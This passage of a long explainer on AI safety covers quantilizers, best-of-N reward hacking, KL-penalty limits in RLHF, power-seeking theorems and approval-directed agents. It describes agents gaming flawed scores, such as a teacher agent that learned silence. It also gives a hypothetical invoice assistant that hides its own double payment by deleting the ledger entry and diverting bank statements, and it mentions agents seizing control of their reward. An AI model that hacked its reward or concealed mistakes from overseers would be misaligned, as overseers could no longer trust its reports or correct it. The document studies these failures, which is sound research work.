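Carey found that quantilizing has no advantage in two other cases. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes either from taking the top-scoring action and accepting the largest possible loss, or from copying the clerk exactly. If neither has a limit, only exact copying guarantees anything. Any departure from the clerk's behavior makes one action more common and another rarer. The first might be very harmful and the second very valuable, in amounts that cancel out in the clerk's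 average. A limit on hidden benefits seems reasonable for paying invoices, but it's hard to see where one would come from for an agent with a broad role in the world.

### Three games where the score was wrong

Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a score that differed from what he wanted.

| | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he wanted | A car that reaches the finish quickly | A one-legged robot that moves forward and stays up | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |
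| Score the agent received | Distance to the right | Average forward lean | The game's own score |
| Human plays recorded | 901 | 3,835 | 380 |
| What the optimizer did | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Leaned forward and fell over | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |
| Quantilizer against imitation | Somewhat worse | Much better at $q = 0.01$, otherwise similar | Somewhat worse |

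The quantilizers learned by behavior cloning on the best-scoring fraction of the human plays. In all three games they did what Carey wanted better than the optimizer did, which got a high score by exploiting the way it was scored. This is encouraging because in Mountain Car and Hopper the hidden part of the reward has no upper limit, so the theory gives no guarantee for those games.

Quantilizing clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, although the paper's abstract reports that it outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Carey attributes the success in Hopper to the demonstrations, because the people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better. Quantilizing did not clearly beat imitation in Video Pinball, the one game where the theory offers a guarantee.

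Lack of data may explain some of this. The top hundredth of the recorded plays contains only about 38 plays for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball, and an imitator that learns from four plays will drift badly. In Video Pinball, a smaller $q$ didn't clearly raise the game score, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce the plays Carey selected. If so, the result is better evidence about behavior cloning than about quantilizers.

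### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-$N$ sampling, which developers of language models routinely use, is closely related to quantilization. A model generates $N$ answers to the same prompt. A reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Best-of-$N$ sampling also caps the chance of a disastrous answer. The system can return an answer only if the model wrote it at least once in $N$ attempts, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times the chance of writing it in a single attempt. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on disasters as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. But the quantilizer always returns an answer from the top tenth, while best-of-10 does so about 65% of the time.

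Measured by KL divergence, best-of-10 stays closer to the base model than the quantilizer does, even though either method can make the worst answer ten times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) puts the divergence of best-of-N from the base model at no more than $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.40 for $N = 10$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be well below this familiar upper limit. The quantilizer's divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

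Quantilizers and best-of-N differ more in how extra computing affects the cap. A designer can run a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and picking at random from the 100 best. Drawing 10,000 and picking at random from the best 1,000 locates the top tenth more accurately and leaves the cap at ten, whereas every extra sample in best-of-N raises the cap.

A small example shows what that can do. Suppose that an answer's true quality equals its rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, except that the top 1% are worthless answers that fool the reward model. The expected quality of best-of-N is then

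$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(0.99)^{N+1}.$$

A single sample averages 0.49. Best-of-10 reaches 0.81, best-of-100 falls to 0.36, and best-of-512 is below 0.01. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ averages 0.85 however many samples it draws. But one with $q = 0.01$ picks only from the worthless answers and averages zero. A designer who kept lowering $q$ would see steady improvement and then a collapse.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as $N$ grows in best-of-N, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They describe a rise followed by a fall as inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on how true quality relates to the score.

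They compare the turning point to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. Their remedy is to find the turning point and stop there. One version chooses among the $N$ answers with probabilities that increase with the score, so it doesn't always pick the top-scoring answer. Another draws a random number of answers each time and comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between score and KL divergence. Tuning any of these requires a set of answers with known true rewards, which is easy to get for arithmetic but hard to get for harms that nobody thought to score.

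How much could a cleverer method promise? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer with a quantity they call coverage. For a given policy, take the answers it would write and average how many times likelier it makes them than the base model does. Call this $C$, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's own answers. For any method of choosing answers, they prove, there are cases where it falls short of some policy with coverage of at most $C$ by at least

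$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If rewards run from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.1 and $C = 100$, the shortfall is 0.25. A quantilizer's coverage is at most $1/q$, so the score overstates its true reward by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$ on average. With the same typical error, this bound is about 0.32 for $q = 0.1$. For $q = 0.01$ it is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

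Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can match the best achievable result if the designer picks the right $N$ and the base model covers good answers very thoroughly. Past a critical value of $N$, however, it provably gets worse. They propose a pessimistic method that accepts or rejects samples so that the accepted ones follow a fixed target distribution with limited coverage. As with the quantilizer, more samples bring the system closer to the target without overshooting it. In their tests on grade-school arithmetic, the pessimistic method's accuracy held steady as $N$ grew, while that of best-of-N fell.

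Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline up to $N = 512$, with a small Llama model writing the answers and a reward model choosing among them. Best-of-N accuracy on the arithmetic problems peaked at 79.3% and ended at 71.5%. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on a harder mathematics test, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

They consider the method of Huang and colleagues too conservative because it holds back unusual answers even when the reward model scores them correctly. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly on an answer, they treat that answer as unfamiliar and subtract a penalty from its score. On the arithmetic problems, this raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy at 512 samples was still 81.1%.

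On the two harder tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer. On BigBench-Hard, this method reached 22.1% with 512 samples, compared with 11.0% for combining the reward score with the penalty. Staying close to typical behavior beat pursuing a bad score, as an advocate of imitation would expect. But part of the gain may come from formatting, because in the examples Yu and colleagues discuss, the familiar answer also followed the required format and the high-scoring wrong answer didn't.

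The penalty also protects in a different way from a quantilizer. The system still returns the highest-scoring answer out of $N$, but with the penalty included in the score. A harmful answer that looks familiar to the small network gets no penalty, and the system can still raise its probability by a factor of up to 512.

### Where a trusted base distribution comes from

Each of these caps is a multiple of the probability that the base distribution gives an act. A designer has only a model of the clerk's probabilities, and the model may be wrong about rare acts. Suppose the clerk would send the company's savings to a stranger once in a million decisions, but the model puts it at once in a thousand. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may then do it as often as once in a hundred. The error would matter less in a plain imitator, which doesn't favor the model's mistakes that score well.

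A careful model of the clerk, such as the imitator that asks her when unsure, would help. If that imitator supplied the base distribution and asked 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would multiply her risk by at most 10.1, as long as the imitator's assumptions held. The system would also have to ask her some questions before deciding what to do.

Quantilizers can also amplify human misconduct, because people sometimes commit fraud and fraud can score well. If one clerk in a thousand would falsify payment dates to improve the on-time figure, up to one in a hundred quantilizers with $q = 0.1$ would. The designer can choose more honest demonstrators, but to set $q$ sensibly she still needs to know how often they do serious harm. If a company will tolerate one disaster in 10,000 decisions and believes that its clerks cause one in a million, it can set $q$ to 0.01. But checking that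 belief would require watching the clerks make several million decisions, which nobody will have done.

Quantilizing also needs a score that separates good actions from bad ones within the range of what people do. If the only way to get a high score is to do something harmful, the top fraction $q$ of actions will be mostly harmful whatever $q$ is. If nearly everything people do scores badly, the agent has few good actions to choose from. MIRI describes a related weakness, which is that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely high or low expected utility.

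### How much selection $q$ buys

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer whose output is limited to a few bits. In a numbered list of actions drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in ten belongs to the top tenth, so the first of these usually comes early, and identifying it takes around $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits. An optimizer that could send a message only slightly longer than that would do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution favors actions with short descriptions, then any plan that takes $n$ bits to describe has probability at least roughly $2^{-n}$, and a quantilizer with $q$ near that level will do about as well as the best such plan. On this view, quantilizing amounts to restricting an AI's output, which the researchers who proposed quantilizers had already found unsatisfactory as a way to control it.

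The second half of that argument depends on the base distribution. If it consists of random computer programs, 40 bits may be enough to specify something very dangerous. If it consists of the clerk's actions, a short program isn't likely just because it is short. The 40 bits are used to choose among her ideas, most of which are sensible.

The first half seems right, and it shows how little a quantilizer can gain. If the scores of the clerk's actions follow a bell curve, the top tenth averages about 1.8 standard deviations above her mean, the top hundredth about 2.7, and the top millionth about 4.9. Moving from a hundredth to a millionth allows 10,000 times as much risk but less than doubles the gain. A quantilizer is therefore most useful where being moderately better than a person is enough. Going far beyond human ability requires another method.

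### Successors and power

Quantilization refines an older idea, satisficing, in which an agent accepts any action that scores above some threshold. A known weakness of satisficers is that they may build a maximizer to do the job, since that also clears the threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer avoids this weakness if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. An accounts clerk, for example, will hardly ever write and launch a powerful optimizer, so a quantilizer based on her actions will hardly ever do so either.

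That works for clerks, but engineers at AI companies routinely build systems that maximize scores. A quantilizer that imitates them may do it often, because a cap of ten times the human rate doesn't restrict an action that people already take often. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. It chooses by score among the designs that people would try, and a design without the safety limit may well score better. The designer would have to rely on the people in the base distribution to keep the limit in place.

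*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises a more general worry by considering what an agent does across many possible goals. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying alive. Survival is best for most goals simply because it leaves more outcomes open. If it left 500 times as many open as dying did, it would be best for at least 500 times as many goals.

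They prove that the same tendency holds for agents that don't optimize hard, including satisficers, agents that take the best of $k$ random draws, and quantilizers. But the theorem about quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, with every outcome equally likely, so it doesn't show that quantilizing human actions does nothing to prevent a search for power. Under a uniform distribution, an agent favors survival even when it chooses completely at random, because it survives in two of the three outcomes. Human conduct isn't uniform. Seizing control of a country might open up many later options, but that doesn't make the clerk more likely to attempt it, and the quantilizer's probability of attempting it is still at most $1/q$ times hers.

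The result is a good reason not to quantilize over random programs or random plans. A human base distribution leaves only ordinary human power-seeking. Clerks, for example, ask for wider access to the accounts, keep copies of files they might need, and avoid being replaced. These actions are common and help raise almost any score, so a quantilizer will probably take them more often than clerks do.

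## Using an imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent

Companies that train language models already use imitation as a restraint, in a looser form than quantilizing. They start with a base model, which only predicts human text, then train it by reward while penalizing it for moving away from its earlier behavior. The reward is meant to make the model more useful, and the penalty to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward.

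*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages:

1. Developers train the base model on human demonstrations of good answers. They keep a frozen copy of the result, or of the base model itself, as the reference model.
2. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt.
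3. Developers train the language model to raise its score, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the reference.

For a prompt $x$, the last stage looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

where $r$ is the score of answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. The trained model comes first in the divergence, which is the order that penalizes it for doing what the reference almost never does. In practice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually arrives at the end of an answer, while each token (a word or piece of a word) carries its own share of the penalty.

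*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the main purpose of penalizing divergence from the reference model is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Ideally, those errors are small for answers like the reference model's. The paper cites earlier experiments in which true quality began to fall once the divergence grew too large.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) compares to a Bayesian update with the reference as the prior:

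$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For Friday's email, suppose the reference pays at once 5% of the time, and the score is 1 for paying and 0 for ringing. The best policy pays at once 12.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 89% with $\beta = 0.2$, and 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. Any other habit that tends to accompany high scores among the reference model's answers also becomes more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this to explain how reward training can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

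### How much risk a KL limit allows

If scores run from 0 to 1, the best policy makes no answer more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. With $\beta$ at about 0.43, this cap is 10, the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the cap is about 22,000, and with $\beta = 0.04$ it is about 72 billion.

However, developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near some target. The total divergence is then limited, but the probability of any particular answer may not be. Suppose a harmful event has probability $p$ under the reference and $x$ under the trained model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows how to split the divergence into a part for whether such an event happens and a remainder:

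$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p} + \text{remainder}.$$

The remainder measures how much the two policies differ within the harmful cases and within the harmless ones. It is never negative, and it is zero if the agent keeps the reference's proportions within each group. An agent with a KL budget of $B$ can therefore reach any $x$ for which the first two terms add up to at most $B$.

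Take a one-in-a-million event and a budget of $\ln 10$, or about 2.303. At $x = 0.203$ the two terms are

$$0.203\,\ln(203{,}000) + 0.797\,\ln(0.797) \approx 2.48 - 0.18 = 2.30,$$

so the limit allows the event about 20% of the time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a divergence of $\ln 10$ too, but it allows the event at most once in 100,000 decisions.

The gap is so large because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. Making an event 200,000 times as likely gives a logarithm of only about 12, and the agent pays that only in the fifth of cases where it causes the event. Rearranging the formula gives

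$$x \;\le\; \frac{B+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)},$$

so the permitted risk falls only with the logarithm of $1/p$. If the event were a million times rarer under the reference, at one in a trillion, the same budget would still allow it about 9.5% of the time.

An agent would use its budget this way only if the harmful event scored well enough, which is realistic when the scores have exploitable flaws. An event with zero probability under the reference stays impossible, but language models usually give every token some probability (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so hardly any text is impossible for them.

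### Close to the imitator, far from the human

These figures assume that the reference behaves exactly like the clerk. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues consider a reference that is only a learned imitator of her. Ordinary imitation training can leave the imitator with a 1% chance of doing something the clerk would never do. An agent with a budget of $\ln 10$ could then do it 64% of the time. Its divergence from the imitator would be within the budget, but its divergence from the clerk would be infinite.

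More training data would seem to be the cure, but their main theorem says that it helps very little, even for an ideal imitator that averages the predictions of all possible programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Suppose something then happens for the first time, such as an invoice in a currency the company has never used. However safe the demonstrators are, there is a policy that earns close to the highest possible reward from then on, and its total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

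$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

Here the $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes it, $U$ is the reward, and $E$ is the new event. The policy must exceed a reward of $v$, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant.

For each program that predicts the clerk, the proof constructs a second program that makes the same predictions until the first invoice in a new currency, then does whatever earns the most reward. The second program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the reward, the event and the search for a good policy.

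If that takes 30 bits, the twin starts with at least about a billionth of the original's weight. The two have made identical predictions in every situation so far, so past data hasn't changed the ratio of their weights. When the invoice arrives, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about a billionth to reward-maximizing behavior. Switching to that behavior adds at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats (units based on natural logarithms), to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, no matter how long the behavior continues. If the limit were 10 nats, the agent could still switch about half the time.

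The agent can also imitate faithfully until the event and save its whole divergence budget for afterwards. A divergence of 21 nats spread over 100,000 later decisions averages about 0.0002 nats per decision, so a limit on the average would have to be extremely tight to prevent the switch.

This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that such two-rule models are too cumbersome for an imitator to favor. A plain imitator would act on the twin's predictions about one time in a billion, which hardly matters. But a reward-seeking agent looks for behavior that scores well, and it can make that rare behavior routine.

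More training data affects the bound only indirectly, by making the events still to come take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. The passage of time alone keeps producing new events with short descriptions, such as "the trillionth email." Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still encounter new road conditions all the time.

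Total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 5%, the agent could move 5% of its probability onto the highest-scoring action, even if the clerk would never take that action and the imitator copied her perfectly.

The theorem concerns a predictor that no computer could run exactly, and it shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The danger also depends on near-maximal reward being harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that could secure maximal reward permanently by taking control of the reward from their designers. An invoice assistant that couldn't do this might use its budget on something much more mundane.

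### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base model Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

The experimenters also used Mixtral as the reference for the agent's own words. They first tried the usual fixed penalty for diverging from it, but once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built the agent so that its total divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a set budget, which is a stricter control than developers normally use. They trained three agents with a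 budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a score of 0.5. Many more replies fit in a conversation when the turns are empty, so the total reward is high. The agent even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of its divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, because the base model itself predicts more silence once a transcript contains several silent turns. The 10-nat agents couldn't keep the whole conversation silent within their limit, but they used almost all of it moving toward silence.

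The experimenters had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from the base model:

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

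Doubling the conversation's length with the same total divergence budget halved the divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. This supports the paper's advice that developers consider total divergence, because an agent can diverge once to change the pattern and then follow it with little further divergence.

A policy that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of at least 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was much further from human teachers than from the model of them. Their estimate is a guess because nobody counted such conversations, and web text may contain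 broken transcripts and blank templates.

In the experiment, reward training amplified a simple, unhumanlike habit within a fairly tight KL limit. This doesn't confirm that policies near the maximum reward are generally simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it were optimal for this reward. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the agent changed its behavior without waiting for an unprecedented event. Its silence made it useless as a teacher but not dangerous.

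In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial images, which fool a classifier with tiny changes to an ordinary picture. The reader suggested checking that text looks normal at several scales, such as token by token and in summary. A summary of the teacher's conversation would have looked strange at once, even where most of its tokens incurred little penalty.

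### Using the cautious imitator as the reference

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the one that asks the human when unsure. That imitator uses the lowest probability from any model it retains, so it never gives an action more probability than the clerk does, provided it has kept the true model of her. Every ratio in the KL divergence is then at least as large when measured from the imitator as when measured from her, so

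$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{clerk}).$$

An agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the clerk. The twins no longer help the agent, because one accurate model among those retained is enough to keep an action's probability low. The paper summarizes the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

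The cautious imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so there may be no policy close to it that always acts. The agent must be free to decline to act, and ideally it would ask the clerk whenever it declines. The proposal is untested because there is no trusted approximation to that imitator.

The proposal also doesn't fix the weakness of KL limits. It keeps the agent from doing anything the clerk would never do, but the agent can still often do what she rarely does. Combining the cautious imitator with a quantilizer's cap would protect against both problems. In the same LessWrong discussion, another reader objected that the plan stops working once someone wants the AI to do what people can't. A person can recognize a cure for malaria and reward it without being able to predict the steps that lead to it.

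### Rewards with extreme errors

Even with a perfect reference, the protection depends on how often the reward's errors are extreme. Kwa and colleagues write the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from the reference and no gain in quality.

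Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so the reference makes an error of a million or more once in a trillion answers. An agent that produces such answers once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10, while its other answers are exactly as good as before. Its divergence from the reference is only about 0.00015 nats. If the chance fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, the same strategy would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

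If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The distinction between light and heavy tails also matters for other forms of selection. For example, if an agent accepts only answers that score above a threshold and the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, its average quality falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises.

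Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

These results suggest that extreme errors weren't a serious problem for those models. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality, which breaks a condition of the favorable theorem. They conclude that the penalty can't fully explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Bounding the score rules out the heavy-tailed failure but not other failures, as the silent teacher example shows, since none of its rewards exceeded 1.

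### Where the agent ends up

A KL penalty usually compares the agent's actions with the base policy's, so it may miss harm that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated patient with diabetes. The agent's score includes the cost of insulin, so the agent learns to give slightly less insulin than the base policy does. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

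They recommend comparing how often the two policies visit each state, a quantity called the occupancy measure. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage from the analysis of best-of-N, minus 1, and so averages the ratio between the policies instead of its logarithm. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$ and a chi-squared divergence of 9, so the three limits are easy to compare:

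| Limit | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million event | Highest chance of a one-in-a-trillion event |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most $\ln 10$ | 20% | 9.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 0.3% | 3 in a million |
| Quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and let $G$ be the agent's gain in score. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

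$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For a single choice with bell-shaped scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ gains about 1.75 standard deviations in score. If the correlation between score and true reward is 0.9, true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least half a standard deviation, but at 0.8 the guarantee drops slightly below zero. There is a proof that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give this kind of guarantee in general.

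In the glucose simulation, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. A KL penalty on actions avoided this collapse but did not improve on the base policy, giving −73.4. A chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Penalties on visited states did better than penalties on actions in all four simulations with many steps. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required knowing the true reward.

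The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, because the answer determines the state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. An assistant that runs the company's payments for a year is much more like the insulin pump than like the chatbot.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models as agents with a KL penalty, but since 2025 published recipes for reasoning models have often dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, removes it because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removal "a common practice" and reports that it did not cause over-optimization or instability. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists several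 projects that omit the penalty and two that keep it with good results. In one project's test, the penalty kept the model so close to its reference model that its mathematics scores stopped improving.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a sensible reason for dropping the penalty. It notes that the penalty belongs to a setting where a learned reward model supplies the score, and suggests that the penalty may be unnecessary when a program can check the answer. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it for a practical reason, because a second model wouldn't fit in GPU memory. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools, keeps the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero.

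Other developers have found reasons to keep the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to fix this. *APO* (2025) found that a model for images and text learned reasoning faster without the penalty but did worse on general tests. *GUI-Libra* (2026) found that, for agents that operate computer screens, coefficients of 0.001 to 0.005 made training more stable and made offline tests better at predicting success in live use.

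Penalties this small help training run smoothly but restrain the agent very little. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the coefficient is 0.001, a rise from the lowest score to the highest is worth up to 1,000 nats of divergence, and the silent teacher needed only 20. (The exact figure depends on how the software scales rewards and penalties.)

The reference policy may not imitate humans. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes its comparison agent for moving away from its own recent behavior, and *ARMOR* (2026) uses as its reference the best version so far of a model already trained by reward. If the reference moves with the agent, the agent can drift far from human behavior in small steps.

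Published practice is mixed, and for reasoning models, a strong penalty for departing from a human-imitating base model is no longer standard. These reports don't show what the largest companies do with their leading models, whose training methods are mostly private. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far an agent can pursue a bad score but doesn't correct the score itself.

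Developers who drop the penalty rely on the score itself, and even checkable scores can have flaws. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model earned reward for correct formatting by producing an empty reasoning section. When the developers added a reward for length, some of its answers contained extra pairs of empty formatting tags.

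## Acting as a human overseer would approve

An approval-directed agent, as Christiano described it on Arbital, chooses each action by predicting how highly its overseer would rate that action on reflection, not by results such as passed tests or settled invoices. It doesn't add up ratings over time, so it has no reason to give up approval today to win more next week.

### A payment made twice

Suppose the email assistant discovers that it has paid a £4,000 invoice twice. It can tell the finance director, or delete the second payment from the ledger, which would hide the mistake unless someone checked the bank statement.

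An imitator admits a mistake as often as the clerk it imitates would. An agent that pursues an outcome, such as a low number of recorded errors, compares the results of admitting the mistake and deleting the entry. Deleting the entry keeps the number at zero as long as nobody finds out, so a capable agent deletes it and then prevents anyone from finding out, perhaps by sending the bank statements to an unused mailbox. An approval-directed assistant works out how the director would rate "delete the entry to conceal a double payment". She would rate it very badly, even if she would never have discovered the deletion, so the assistant tells her about the mistake.

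This works only if the assistant predicts how she would rate the action if she knew what it really was. If it predicts how she would react to the tidied ledger, deletion again gets a high predicted rating.

The director can approve of actions that she couldn't carry out or think of herself. After the double payment, the assistant could check five years of payments, 60,000 in all, against the bank's records overnight to look for other duplicates. No clerk would do that, so an imitator would hardly ever do it either, but the director only has to recognize that it's a good idea. She also doesn't have to say what state the company's accounts should end up in, as she would if she were giving the assistant a goal.

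Christiano accepts that the overseer's foresight limits the agent. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. But the agent predicts most ratings instead of asking for them, so it can aim for the rating she would give after hours of thought, with help from assistants and powerful computers. She could also rate much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore. Billions of such decisions, each of which makes sense to her, could produce much better play than her own.

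### Why a rough idea of the overseer might be enough

Christiano expects the scheme to tolerate errors partly because even a crude model of people is enough to rule out the worst actions, and he applies the same reasoning to actions that take control away from people. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he considers an agent that could learn more about its user's wishes by taking the user's brain apart, which the user would plainly reject. If a user tells the agent to switch off, and would rate that above staying on, the agent switches off even if it believes it could do more good by staying on.

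The agent might still misunderstand what the overseer wants in ordinary matters. Christiano thinks that simple misunderstandings would leave the agent inert rather than hostile, and that the overseer can guard against deeper ones by rating the action of consulting her highly.

His other main reason is that judging actions requires a less capable overseer than judging outcomes does. Anyone who judges outcomes for a very powerful agent may have to evaluate a future that spans billions of years. To rate an action, the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, but nothing more. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the agent's evidence gives a 70% chance that it is in box A. An overseer who has the same evidence and thinks for as long will also prefer box A, so the agent does just as well by predicting her opinion as by predicting where the diamond is. So an overseer slightly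 more capable than the agent might be enough, and people could start with a weak agent and a simple overseer and strengthen both together.

Even a well-informed overseer has to choose her ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so the agent drives. If she instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for driving onto one that collapses, and 0.995 for turning back, the agent turns back, because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99.

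The argument about gross harm is convincing when anyone can see the harm in the action itself. An assistant needs almost no understanding of the director to predict that she would object if it emptied the company's account. But if the assistant knows that a supplier's new bank account belongs to a fraudster and the director doesn't, she may well approve of paying into it. Being cleverer than the assistant doesn't help her here, because she lacks a particular fact. The claim that she need only be slightly more capable than the assistant therefore depends on her learning what it knows.

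### Evaluators who approved of wrong answers

In practice, models learn what people approve of from ratings that people often give in a hurry. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects the people who check the results.

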